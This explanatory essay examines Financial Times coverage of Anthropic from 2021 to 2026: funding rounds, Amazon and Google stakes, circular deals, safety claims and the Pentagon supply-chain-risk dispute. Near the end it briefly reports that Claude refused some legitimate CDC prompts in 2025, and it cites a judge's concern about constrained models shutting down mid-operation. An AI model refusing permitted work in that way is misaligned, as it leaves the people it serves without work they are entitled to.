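# How the Financial Times has covered Anthropic's funding, governance and claims to safety

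## The newspaper, the company and its first large investors, 2021 to 2024

The Financial Times (FT) is a business newspaper based in London and owned by Nikkei, a Japanese media group. In a profile on the careers site WomenTech Network, the FT reported one million paying readers, three-quarters of them digital. Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that makes Claude, a family of language models (the software behind chatbots). FT reporters were writing about Anthropic by May 2021, when it was four months old and had just raised $124mn. They were still covering it in November 2026, when the company first sold shares to the public, in the largest such sale on record. Much of the coverage is about who supplied Anthropic's money and on what terms. The rest is about its claim to build AI more carefully than its rivals do. The two subjects are hard to separate because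 building AI the way Anthropic's founders intended turned out to be very expensive.

### How the paper reports on a private company

Companies listed on a stock exchange must publish accounts. Anthropic had no such duty until it prepared its listing, so reporters had to get its figures from investors, employees, bankers and sometimes people who had considered investing and decided against it. Most of these sources are bound by confidentiality, so FT stories attribute their facts to "people familiar with the matter". Readers can infer from this phrase that a source had access to the information, but not which side of the deal the source was on.

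That matters a lot in stories about fundraising, because existing investors gain when a newspaper reports that others will pay more for their shares, and a company raising money gains from an impression of heavy demand. A leaked figure can be accurate and still be only one side's opening position in a negotiation.

The FT has rules for unnamed sources. In Press Gazette's *When is off the record out of order?* (2005), a survey of British newsrooms, FT spokeswoman Joanna Manning-Cooper said that the paper presses sources to go on the record, but that regulation often stops them. She added that reporters must put any criticism to the company concerned and print its answer, "even when it's no comment". This rule protects companies against unfair attacks but does much less against flattering leaks, since a company loses nothing by declining to comment on a high valuation. In the same survey, Simon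 Westrop, head of legal at the regional publisher Newsquest, wanted reporters to ask whether an unnamed source had an ulterior motive, which is probably the more useful question here. In its *FT Editorial Code of Practice* (2021), the paper claims a particular responsibility for standards in financial journalism, but the practical test of a funding story is whether later documents confirm it.

In 2024 the FT also became a customer of Anthropic. *Financial Times Launches Generative AI Chatbot for Subscribers*, an article on the trade site Voicebot, describes Ask FT, a tool that answers professional subscribers' questions using two decades of FT articles. The tool runs on Claude 3, then Anthropic's newest model. A customer has far less at stake than a shareholder, but readers would still want to know about the tie.

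A few of the paper's reporters have covered Anthropic repeatedly. Richard Waters and Miles Kruppa wrote the May 2021 report. Madhumita Murgia, the paper's AI editor, interviewed Anthropic's chief executive in 2024. George Hammond and Cristina Criddle, who work from San Francisco, have covered much of the later fundraising.

### Run-rate revenue and valuations

Their stories use a few financial terms, including run-rate revenue (some outlets write "annualized revenue"), which scales revenue from a recent short period up to a full year. Suppose a small software firm sells $2mn of subscriptions in June. Its run-rate revenue is twelve times that, or $24mn, but it may have taken in only $10mn over the previous twelve months because it had fewer customers for most of that time. A fast-growing company's run-rate revenue is well above what it has actually earned in a year, and one unusually good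 month can inflate the figure. The Information, a technology news site, multiplied a month's revenue by twelve in March 2025 when it put Anthropic's run-rate revenue at $1.4bn, or a little more than $115mn a month.

The firm now raises $20mn from investors who agree that it is worth $80mn before their investment. Its pre-money valuation is $80mn, its post-money valuation is $100mn, and the new investors own 20 per cent. A headline can accurately use either valuation. Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) specified a valuation of $3.5bn "not including dollars raised", so the post-money figure was about $4.5bn. Reporters often don't specify which valuation they are using. An FT article of January 2026, carried by The Irish Times (2026), reported that Anthropic was in talks on a round of $25bn or more "valuing the company at $350 billion".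 That could mean either valuation, and the two would differ by at least $25bn.

### The founding and the first round

Dario Amodei had been vice president of research at OpenAI, the laboratory that later released ChatGPT, and his sister Daniela had been its vice president of safety and policy. They left at the end of 2020, and at least nine colleagues joined them at Anthropic, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). The founders set it up in Delaware as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors may legally weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. The form demands little proof. As AI Business pointed out, such a company must tell its stockholders every other year that it is serving the public benefit, and nobody audits the answer. (The founders later added a stronger device,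 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with no financial stake that elects most of the board.)

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the $124mn round. Dustin Moskovitz of Facebook, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, James McClave of Infotech and the Center for Emerging Risk Research also took part. None of them sold cloud computing. According to a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, the FT reported years later, citing people familiar with the matter, that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, had also invested early on. He was not on the public list of early backers.

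The FT covered the round on 28 May 2021 in *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism* (Waters and Kruppa, 2021). The article cited "two people familiar with the split", who attributed it to differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1bn in 2019. Andy Matuschak quotes the sentence in *Anthropic AI*, a page of his public research notes.

The founders gave a different account. In a 2022 interview that Matuschak also quotes, Dario Amodei described a "focused bet" on scaling plus safety. He and his colleagues had been making that bet inside a larger organisation and wanted a whole organisation devoted to it. He was more explicit in Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), where he said his group believed more strongly than most people at OpenAI that models keep improving almost without limit as developers put more computing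 power into them, and that computing power alone does not give a model good values. He did not mention Microsoft in either answer. The versions are compatible, and each suits its teller, since a founder looking for staff and investors would rather describe a programme than a quarrel. A later account by the journalist Keach Hagey, which the AI news site The Decoder summarised, adds personal grievances and questions of status.

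The FT's own account of the departures from OpenAI has also shifted. In February 2023 the paper again began with Microsoft's investment, but added the fear that commerce would "detract from its original focus on the safety of advanced AI". By January 2026, in an article carried by The Irish Times, it said Amodei had left after clashing with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, over the company's direction and "AI guardrails". That explanation leaves out Microsoft. (The same sentence dates Anthropic's founding to 2020, the year of the departures, which is a month or so too early.) Three short passages over five years are thin evidence, but they move from a dispute about a corporate investor towards a dispute about safety, which is closer to how Anthropic describes itself.

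The Financial Times's 2021 headline mentioned a rebellion, a record sum and a schism, but not safety. The trade press was more willing to use the company's own label. AI Business wrote directly under its headline that Anthropic "bills itself as a 'safety and research' company", wording that implies some distance from the claim.

### Google's stake

Amodei's first belief, about computing power, explains what happened next, because a company that expects to improve its models by spending more and more on computation has to find someone who owns many computers.

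At the start of February 2023 the FT broke the news that Google had invested about $300mn in Anthropic for a stake of roughly 10 per cent. The deal dated from late 2022 and, by the FT's account, nobody had reported it before. Mollman (2023), writing in Fortune on 4 February, credited the FT for the size of the stake. The trade publication Data Center Dynamics also cited the FT for the investment and described the news as a leak. Google and Anthropic themselves announced a cloud partnership that week.

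Google confirmed to the FT that it had invested in Anthropic and had a large cloud contract with it, but declined to say more, according to ETCentric's *Google's Investment in Anthropic Heats Up the AI Arms Race* (2023). Three unnamed people familiar with the arrangement told the paper about the 10 per cent stake and the condition attached to the money. If the percentage was right and Google bought new shares at a single price, the post-money valuation was about $3bn. Google held 14 per cent according to court papers that emerged in 2025, but by then it had invested several times more, so that figure cannot be used to check the earlier one.

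The deal required Anthropic to spend the money on Google's cloud computing. This is an early example of what financial reporters now call a circular deal, in which a company's investors are also its suppliers or customers, so that money flows back to them. Google paid $300mn for a tenth of Anthropic, which would return the money over time as payment for using Google's machines. Google also gained a large customer, and its real cost was whatever it spent on running the machines. The restriction was milder than it sounds, because Anthropic would have spent at least that much on computing anyway, though it did lose some freedom to choose other suppliers.

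It is less clear how much freedom the contract left. Data Center Dynamics called it exclusive, but the companies said "preferred cloud provider", a phrase Meyer (2023) quoted back at them in *Amazon has good reason to become Anthropic's new AI BFF* when Amazon became involved seven months later. "Preferred" fits what followed much better than "exclusive".

The FT reported that Google's cloud division, under the former Oracle executive Thomas Kurian, made the investment as part of an effort to catch up with Microsoft, whose work with OpenAI had given it a lead. Microsoft was building OpenAI's technology into its own products, whereas Google's role was "limited to acting as the company's tech supplier", in the FT's words as quoted by ETCentric. The FT also reported that $500mn of the more than $700mn Anthropic had raised before Google invested came from Alameda Research, the hedge fund of Sam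 Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed in November 2022. Anthropic's largest backer was bankrupt, and the administrators were considering selling its Anthropic shares to repay creditors.

The Financial Times again mentioned safety in the body of the story, in the sentence about the break with OpenAI, while its headline was about Google's $300mn investment. Fortune, reporting the same deal a day later, used the word "safety" in its headline.

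### Amazon's deal

Amazon and Anthropic announced Amazon's investment themselves, on 25 September 2023. Adam Selipsky, the head of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, confirmed on Bloomberg Television that the first payment was $1.25bn, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon to invest up to $4 billion in AI startup Anthropic* (2023). Amazon could add $2.75bn later, for a total of $4bn. Confino (2023) noted in *What is Anthropic?* that Amazon took a minority stake but disclosed neither its size nor a valuation, and that Anthropic declined to comment. The companies were more open about the amount invested than in the Google deal, but gave less information about the price.

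In return, Anthropic agreed to run most of its work on AWS and to train and operate future models on Trainium and Inferentia, chips Amazon designed to compete with Nvidia's. That gave Amazon a demanding customer for hardware that was still unproven. Amazon's customers would get early access to some Claude features through Bedrock, a service that rents out AI models. Hit 96.7's *Amazon to invest up to $4 billion in AI startup Anthropic* reports that both companies promised to keep future versions of Claude on Bedrock for years to come, and that Anthropic's agreement with Google would continue.

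Anthropic's reasons were clear from an investor presentation that TechCrunch had obtained. The company planned to build a model ten times more capable than the best of the day and expected to spend $1bn on it over 18 months, according to ETCentric's *Amazon Plans to Invest Up to $4 Billion in AI Startup Anthropic* (2023). Google's $300mn would have covered less than a third of that.

Axios' *Amazon makes billion-dollar AI move with Anthropic* (2023) credits the FT with comparing Amazon's new relationship with Anthropic to Microsoft's with OpenAI. The comparison was pointed because the FT's sources had said in 2021 that Microsoft's $1bn investment in OpenAI set off the dispute that led to Anthropic's founding, and Anthropic had now accepted a promise of up to $4bn from Amazon. Having two rival suppliers gave each less hold over Anthropic than a single one would have had, and 2025 court papers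 showed that Google's shares carried no votes and no board seat. These limits on control do not address the older worry in the FT's account, that a laboratory needing this much money will drift towards whatever earns it. By the time of the Amazon deal, much of the press treated safety as background. Confino, for example, wrote that Anthropic was "originally billing itself as a 'safer' AI company", as though it had stopped doing so.

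Later in 2023 Anthropic secured $500mn from Google's parent, Alphabet, which promised another $1.5bn over time. In November 2024 Amazon invested a further $4bn, bringing its total to $8bn, and remained a minority investor, according to the Associated Press report *Amazon to invest an additional $4 billion in AI startup Anthropic* (ABC News, 2024). Anthropic also began working with Amazon's engineers on the design of later Trainium chips. The FT had written in February 2023 about the influence that a few large technology companies were gaining over AI developers that needed their computers. Britain's competition regulator examined the Amazon partnership with a similar concern. In September 2024 it decided against a deeper inquiry because the deal fell outside its jurisdiction, so it did not have to decide whether the concern was justified, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ.

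### The "Machines of Loving Grace" interview

Late in 2024 Murgia interviewed Amodei for the FT, in question-and-answer form, about "Machines of Loving Grace", a long essay Amodei had published in October. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* describes the essay as an account of AI's positive possibilities, and Amodei told the policy podcast ChinaTalk that it was about the good uses of very powerful AI. This was a change of emphasis for a man whose company was known for its warnings, and it gave the FT a way to ask about more than funding.

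Amodei's claim in the interview that democracies must keep the lead in AI is the one most relevant to the rest of the coverage. In the essay he proposes that a coalition of democratic states secure the supply of advanced chips, build powerful systems quickly and keep the chips from adversaries, then offer other countries a share of the benefits in exchange for their support. If he is right, a safety-minded company has a duty to stay at the front of the field, and the billions from Google and Amazon serve its mission. That conclusion is convenient for a company that has to keep raising money. The argument is weakest in assuming that whoever leads will behave well. A lead allows time for caution only if the leader is willing to use it that way, and competitors at home (OpenAI, Google itself) put pressure on Anthropic whatever China does.

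The position was settled company policy. After the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Anthropic named three subjects it wanted the next summit to focus on. The need for democracies to keep the lead in AI came before the technology's risks on its list.

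## Private funding and the stakes of Amazon and Google, January 2025 to May 2026

In January 2025 investors were preparing to value Anthropic at about $60bn, and sixteen months later they valued it at $965bn. The FT reported several of the steps in between before the company announced them, so readers can compare its figures with what Anthropic and its investors later disclosed.

### Google's further $1bn

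In January 2025 the FT reported that Google was investing more than $1bn in Anthropic, on top of the roughly $2bn it had already committed. The FT cited four people with knowledge of the situation, and both companies declined to comment. The Irish Times ran the full text as *Google invests further $1bn in OpenAI rival Anthropic* (2025). The article also reported that Anthropic was close to raising a separate $2bn from venture capital firms, led by Lightspeed Venture Partners, at a valuation of about $60bn. CNBC had already reported those talks, as John K. Waters noted in *Google Reportedly Investing $1 Billion in AI Startup Anthropic*.

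Later reports supported both the valuation and the FT's revenue figure. Investors settled on $61.5bn in March, according to the technology news site GeekWire. One person with knowledge of Anthropic's finances had told the FT that annualised revenue reached $1bn in December 2024, and Anthropic (2025) gave about the same figure for the start of 2025 when it published its growth record that September.

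The January article gave more space to regulators than to safety. The US Federal Trade Commission, under Lina Khan, had been reviewing the Google and Amazon investments, and the FT wrote that dealmakers were growing more confident with Khan about to leave. The article mentioned Anthropic's focus on safety in one sentence, describing it as a way for the company to stand out from its rivals.

### What Amazon had paid, and what it could own

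In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that Amazon was considering another multibillion-dollar investment in Anthropic, beyond the $8bn it had already invested. The paper had interviewed more than a dozen executives, board members and investors at the two companies. Several spoke on the record, unusually for a funding story, but most of them had reason to praise the alliance, and the unnamed sources were more candid. An Anthropic investor complained that Google's salespeople pushed its own Gemini models at every opportunity, while Amazon's sold Claude by default. An Amazon executive said that Anthropic "look to us to solve a lot of their problems", which is in some tension with Anthropic's statement in the same article that no single technology giant owned or dominated it.

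Amazon had invested in Anthropic through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can turn into shares. For example, if an investor lends a start-up $1mn with the right to convert at $10 a share, the loan can become 100,000 shares. If the shares rise to $25, the note is worth about $2.5mn.

That difference explains why accounts of Amazon's investment give both $8bn and $13.8bn. Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2025), a quarterly report to the US markets regulator, lists notes of $1.25bn, $2.75bn and $1.3bn, and a commitment to invest another $2.7bn by the end of the year, which add up to $8bn. It puts the "fair value" of the holding, meaning the price Amazon could expect to sell it for, at about $13.8bn. Anthropic's shares had no market price, so this estimate rested partly on Amazon's own assumptions.

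The FT distinguished the two figures. But SiliconANGLE's summary of the FT story, *Amazon weighing new multibillion-dollar investment in Anthropic* (2025), reported the estimate as money spent, stating that Amazon had "already invested about $13.8 billion". Even the lower figure, $8bn, may have been premature. Amazon had paid in only $5.3bn by the end of March, so the FT's "already" was right only if the remaining $2.7bn arrived in the next three months or so.

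Amazon had also begun converting its notes. Early in 2025 it exchanged some for nonvoting preferred stock and recorded a gain of about $3.3bn. GeekWire explained that Amazon's profits did not include increases in the notes' value until the notes became shares. Anthropic's higher valuation could then raise Amazon's reported earnings without Anthropic paying Amazon anything.

The Financial Times reported in its July article that Amazon's and Google's stakes were capped at "well below" a third of Anthropic, and that neither company had votes, board seats or board observers. SiliconANGLE described this as a stake "under 33%", which is the version many readers will have seen. That figure is accurate but makes the cap sound higher than the FT had suggested.

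The prospectus for Anthropic's November 2026 stock market listing gave actual figures. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amazon's notes convert only while its stake is at or below 12 per cent. Amazon owned 14.6 per cent at the listing, all of it without votes, so its remaining notes did not convert. Converting them all would have raised its stake to 23.6 per cent, still well below a third. The FT's description is therefore consistent with the prospectus, as is its statement about votes.

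The 12 per cent limit is an odd protection, because Amazon itself seems to have decided whether to waive it. Lichtenberg reported that Amazon "chose not to waive" the limit, so SiliconANGLE's statement that Anthropic had capped the stake may have the parties the wrong way round, although the terms could also have changed after July 2025. Google's holding of roughly 14 per cent had a hard contractual cap, as Fortune (2026) reported, and Google held 13.4 per cent at the listing.

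### The $20bn round that became $30bn

In September 2025 Anthropic announced that it had raised $13bn at a post-money valuation of $183bn. Investors had therefore valued the company at $170bn before the new money, nearly three times the March figure. Anthropic's run-rate revenue had passed $5bn in August, consistent with the "more than $4bn" that the FT's sources had given in July.

Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia then promised a combined investment of up to $15bn. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to buy $30bn of computing from Microsoft's Azure cloud, running on Nvidia systems, according to The Decoder. Much of the confusion in the following weeks probably arose because only some people were counting this $15bn.

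On 7 January 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Raising $10 Billion at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) put the next round at $10bn, at a valuation of $350bn "before the new investment". Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, and the investment firm Coatue were to lead. On 18 January the FT reported that the venture capital firm Sequoia, already a backer of OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, was joining a $25bn round at a $350bn valuation, according to DQINDIA's *Anthropic targets USD 350 billion valuation as Sequoia joins mega round* (2026). On 27 January the FT put the round at about $20bn, double the original target, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Set to Raise About $20B in Fundraising Deal* (2026).

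The $25bn and $20bn figures probably cover different money, so the lower one may not be a correction. The $25bn matches the original $10bn plus the $15bn from Microsoft and Nvidia. The $20bn was to come from "venture capitalists and other investors", which doesn't describe Microsoft or Nvidia very well.

In February Anthropic announced that it had raised $30bn at a post-money valuation of $380bn. That implies a pre-money valuation of $350bn, exactly the figure the FT had reported. The amount raised was $10bn more than the paper's last figure. Anthropic said the $30bn included "a portion" of the money that Microsoft and Nvidia had already promised, which accounts for some of the difference. The company did not disclose the size of that portion, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the extra $10bn was new demand.

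A doubled target is also weak evidence of heavy demand, because a company sets its own target and can set it low.

### New commitments in April, and an early investor

Amazon and Google both invested again in April 2026. Amazon invested $5bn, with up to $20bn more to follow. Days later Google committed $10bn, with up to $30bn more, according to Axios' *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet*. The extra $30bn depends on Anthropic hitting performance targets. The listing documents later showed that these could be revenue targets, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Amazon's commitment fits the talks the FT had described nine months earlier, although it had given no verifiable amount.

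Google invested in Anthropic at February's pre-money valuation of $350bn, according to Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). Within about a month, other investors were agreeing to $900bn, so Google's $10bn stake had more than doubled on paper. Google presumably got such a good price because it was also offering Anthropic a large expansion of computing capacity, which most investors could not match.

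In May, the Financial Times reported in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis emerges as early Anthropic investor* that Hassabis was an angel investor in Anthropic, meaning he put in his own money when the company was young. People close to Anthropic told the paper that Dario Amodei considers Hassabis a role model.

The article is mostly about Hassabis's influence over start-ups founded by former DeepMind staff. It does not give the size or date of his investment in Anthropic, or establish whether he still holds it. The article therefore shows a personal tie between the two laboratories, but readers cannot judge from it whether Hassabis has a serious financial interest in a rival.

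### The $30bn round that became $65bn

Also in May, the FT reported that Anthropic had agreed terms for a $30bn round at a valuation of $900bn. This time the paper called the valuation pre-money and cited two people familiar with the deal, as Quartz (2026) noted. Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia were to lead the round, investing at least $2bn each. Three of the four also owned stakes in OpenAI, and observers did not expect Amazon or Google to take part, according to The Decoder.

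On 28 May Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65bn at a post-money valuation of $965bn. The valuation again matches the earlier figure, since $900bn plus the $65bn raised is $965bn, but the amount raised was again higher, this time more than double.

The FT's *Anthropic finalises $65bn funding deal to surpass OpenAI's valuation* explained most of the gap. It gave the $30bn as the target for financial institutions alone. Another $15bn came from large cloud companies that had committed it earlier, including $5bn from Amazon. The other $10bn equals Google's April commitment, though neither Anthropic nor the FT named Google as its source. Amazon and Google, which were not supposed to take part in the round, therefore probably supplied almost a quarter of it, with money they had already announced.

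That leaves $50bn, $20bn above the target. The FT partly credited what it called infrastructure partners, and the round included the three leading memory-chip makers, Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix. Nobody disclosed how much each invested.

The FT's valuations were more reliable than its amounts, which makes sense because lead investors have to settle a price before others can decide whether to join, while the total can keep growing until the company stops accepting money. The total also depends on what the company includes. Anthropic's two announcements of 2026 add up to $95bn, but readers had already heard about at least $15bn of that, plus an undisclosed amount from Microsoft and Nvidia.

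The FT's opening sentence said the round would "nearly treble" Anthropic's valuation, which was less precise than the FT's own figures. The pre-money valuation rose about 2.6 times, from $350bn in February to $900bn in May, and the post-money valuation about 2.5 times, from $380bn to $965bn. The multiple reaches almost 2.8 only if February's pre-money figure is compared with May's post-money one.

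### Circular deals and borrowed chips

The Financial Times raised the subject of circular deals when it covered the chipmakers' investment. Anthropic is an end customer for the memory that Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix make, and the paper grouped their investment with earlier agreements by Anthropic and OpenAI with cloud providers and chipmakers. It said such arrangements had increased concern about a bubble in the sector, but did not name anyone who held this concern or explain how a bubble would form.

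The usual argument is that a supplier invests in an AI company, which spends the money on the supplier's products. The supplier reports higher sales, its shares rise, and it can afford to invest again. Both companies can look healthy even if few outside customers are paying for AI, as long as money keeps moving between them.

Google's 2023 deal looked quite like this, since its $300mn went straight back to Google as payment for computing. The 2026 deals are different because Anthropic's purchases from its investors far exceed what it receives from them. Anthropic agreed to spend $100bn on computing from Amazon, Axios reported, while Amazon committed at most $25bn in April. Most of the rest has to come from Anthropic's customers, who by May were paying at a run rate of more than $47bn a year. That is strong evidence that the sales are real.

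The more serious risk is that Anthropic owes the money even if it loses customers. Lichtenberg found that the prospectus listed minimum commitments of about $121.3bn to Google by July 2033 and $110bn to Amazon by April 2036, payable "regardless of actual usage". If Anthropic's growth stalled, Amazon and Google could lose money both as its suppliers and as its shareholders. Amazon had already recorded $62.9bn of gains on private investments in the first nine months of 2026, mostly from Anthropic stock.

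The Financial Times article is most informative about debt. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were assembling a loan of roughly $36bn to buy custom chips, designed by Google and Broadcom, for Anthropic to lease. Broadcom agreed to pay the senior lenders, those first in line for repayment, if Anthropic missed a payment. With that promise, the senior part of the loan was expected to pay 1.5 to 1.75 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate. The part that relied on Anthropic's ability to pay was to yield about 8 to 8.5 per cent.

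If the benchmark were 4 per cent, the senior lenders would get at most 5.75 per cent. Some of the difference is ordinary compensation for being repaid after the senior lenders, but some reflects doubt about Anthropic. Lenders don't share in the gains if the company thrives, so they think harder about what happens if it doesn't. They were asking for a sizeable premium in the same month that shareholders agreed to a $900bn valuation.

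The loan is also circular, even though Broadcom gets no shares from it, because Broadcom is guaranteeing a customer's payments for chips it helped design. The FT named Blackstone as an arranger of the debt and, a few paragraphs later, as an investor in the $65bn round, but did not remark on the overlap. By October the listing documents showed $42bn of Broadcom chip notes at 9 per cent interest. Rijo described the interest as compounding instead of being paid in cash. The notes may or may not be a later form of the same borrowing.

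### How much of this was about safety

The Financial Times article on the $65bn round does not use the word "safety", though three of its 22 paragraphs touch on related subjects. One concerns Mythos, the model Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. Another repeats the company's description of its new Opus 4.8 model as more "honest". The third mentions Anthropic's legal fight with the Defense Department, which the paper said had "scarcely dented" the company's financial progress.

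The July 2025 article on Amazon explained the founders' departure from OpenAI in a single clause, saying they left "over ethical and safety concerns". By then, the FT had already stopped citing Microsoft's investment as a reason, though it had been central to the paper's account in 2021.

Funding stories are short and their readers mostly want the numbers, so some of this is unsurprising. Anthropic's own announcements were also inconsistent about safety. In September 2025 it listed safety research among the uses of its new money. Its announcement of the $30bn round mentioned safety only in a quotation from an executive at GIC, one of the lead investors. For the $65bn round, Anthropic put safety and interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model) first among the things the money would advance, ahead of computing capacity. The FT wrote that the money would go towards computing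 capacity and did not mention the research. Most of it probably did go there, since Anthropic had promised more than $200bn to Amazon and Google.

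## Safety claims, policy positions and conflict with the US government in 2026

The FT's report on the $65bn round barely mentioned safety, but the paper published three longer pieces about it in the spring and early summer of 2026. John Thornhill, its innovation editor, interviewed Dario Amodei for the series "Lunch with the FT". On 6 May an episode of the technology podcast FT Tech Tonic, *AI Labs* (2026), asked whether Anthropic was "really the good guys". In early June Madhumita Murgia asked in a profile whether the company could keep its founding principles as it went to market.

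Thornhill said on the podcast that he had wanted to see how the company was run. Lapshin and Kotova, writing for the news site Oninvest, recount an FT interview that matches his description. Most of the evidence in the interview comes from Amodei's own answers. They say the FT also reported critics' view that Amodei's principles happen to suit Anthropic's commercial interests.

On the podcast, Murad Ahmed, the FT's technology news editor, questioned his colleagues Thornhill and Cristina Criddle. Nobody from Anthropic took part, so Thornhill relayed Amodei's replies. Murgia's profile is probably the FT report that the website AI Directory summarised without naming its author. That report contrasted Anthropic's promise of safer AI with the pressure to grow, and cited analysts, the latest funding round and the company's filing for an initial public offering (IPO). According to the summary, Anthropic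 responded that it was keeping two limits on military use and controlling who could use its most dangerous model.

Those two subjects, the quarrel with the Pentagon and the release of Mythos, run through all of this coverage.

### What the Pentagon asked for

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200mn. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses" (the FT and others quote the phrase as "all lawful purposes"). Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. *Order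 on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, lists these facts as undisputed.

Anthropic wanted the exception for autonomous weapons because it thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for them, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, it objected to the word "lawful". Amodei argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would protect Americans less than it appeared to.

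On the podcast, Thornhill explained the Pentagon's argument that a private company had no business telling a democratic government how to use technology for lawful purposes. This is a serious argument, since voters can remove a government but not Amodei. But it only shows that the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors.

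The FT was not always clear about who had tried to change the terms. Ahmed introduced the subject by saying that Anthropic had signed a deal and then "seemed to object to how it was being used". The court's order shows that every version of the Pentagon's usage policy had contained both restrictions, and that the Pentagon wanted them removed. Thornhill described this correctly in his reply. AI Directory's summary of the June report describes the company as asking for two exceptions, which again makes the restrictions sound new. The wording affects which side appears to have gone back on the deal.

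### The designation and the courts

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5pm on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon and every other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats seem hard to reconcile, because the first treats Anthropic as a threat to national security and the second treats it as essential to national security.

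Amodei refused publicly on the 26th, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it wanted. At 3:47pm on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military, and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

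Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, which is why the rulings seem to contradict each other. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company on 26 March. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). The FT published its three pieces while the courts were split. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that Anthropic could not sign new defence contracts during this period.

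Lin ruled heavily against the government in her final judgment on 27 August, finding that the administration had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. The government had first argued that Anthropic might tamper with Claude through a back door after delivering it. By August it had backed away from that theory and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company. Lin also noted that just after the designation, officials were still pursuing a contract and telling Anthropic "we are very close here".

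Four weeks later the Washington court upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down during military operations. Lin's findings address only part of this concern. Anthropic cannot interfere with a model that the Pentagon is already running, but the model can still refuse a task because of its training. Something similar happened in 2025, when Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. However, the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic worked to fix the problem, so the incident is weak evidence about the version built for national security.

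On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree.

Thornhill said in May that it was "very hard to see how they could get an IPO away" during a live dispute with the government. Anthropic nevertheless listed on 19 November, when the dispute was still live and the more recent ruling had gone against it. According to a headline on Fortune's *Dario Amodei* page, the company included the feud among the risk factors in its prospectus.

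Thornhill's doubt was reasonable at the time, because he expected the designation to cost Anthropic all its federal contracts, and the ban on contractors threatened much more than that. By the time of the listing, Lin had struck down both the contractor ban and the government-wide ban. That left mostly the loss of Pentagon work, which investors can price. The FT had judged the financial damage slight in its report on the May funding round, and that assessment proved more accurate than Thornhill's.

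### Mythos and the charge of marketing

Criddle explained on the podcast that Anthropic had meant Mythos to be the next general version of Claude, until testing showed how good it was at hacking. Earlier models, including Anthropic's, could already find flaws in software, she said. She thought the significant advance was in writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of a flaw. Anthropic gave Mythos only to vetted partners so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. Lapshin and Kotova report Anthropic's claim that the model had found thousands of unknown flaws, some 27 years old, in operating systems and web browsers.

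Central bankers, ministers and regulators were alarmed, and many asked for access. Criddle reported that critics suspected Anthropic of stirring up fear to make its product look unique. They said rival models and Anthropic's previous one could do much of the same work.

Amodei laughed when Thornhill put the marketing charge to him. Thornhill thought frightening people would be a peculiar way to sell software. Amodei gave a fuller answer on whether a private company should hold such a capability at all. Some people had suggested nationalising Anthropic. He said it would be too dangerous for any single company or government to control the technology, and that this was why Anthropic was sharing it with partners.

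He also expected open-source and Chinese developers to match Mythos within six to twelve months. A company that only wanted to promote its product would be unlikely to tell customers that a free equivalent was less than a year away, although the warning does give them a reason to hurry. The US government's behaviour is better evidence that the capability was real, because officials wanted to use Mythos even though they had good reason to belittle it. Lin's order records that in August, while officials were telling her court that they could not trust Anthropic, the government was discussing working with the company on Mythos in several sensitive areas.

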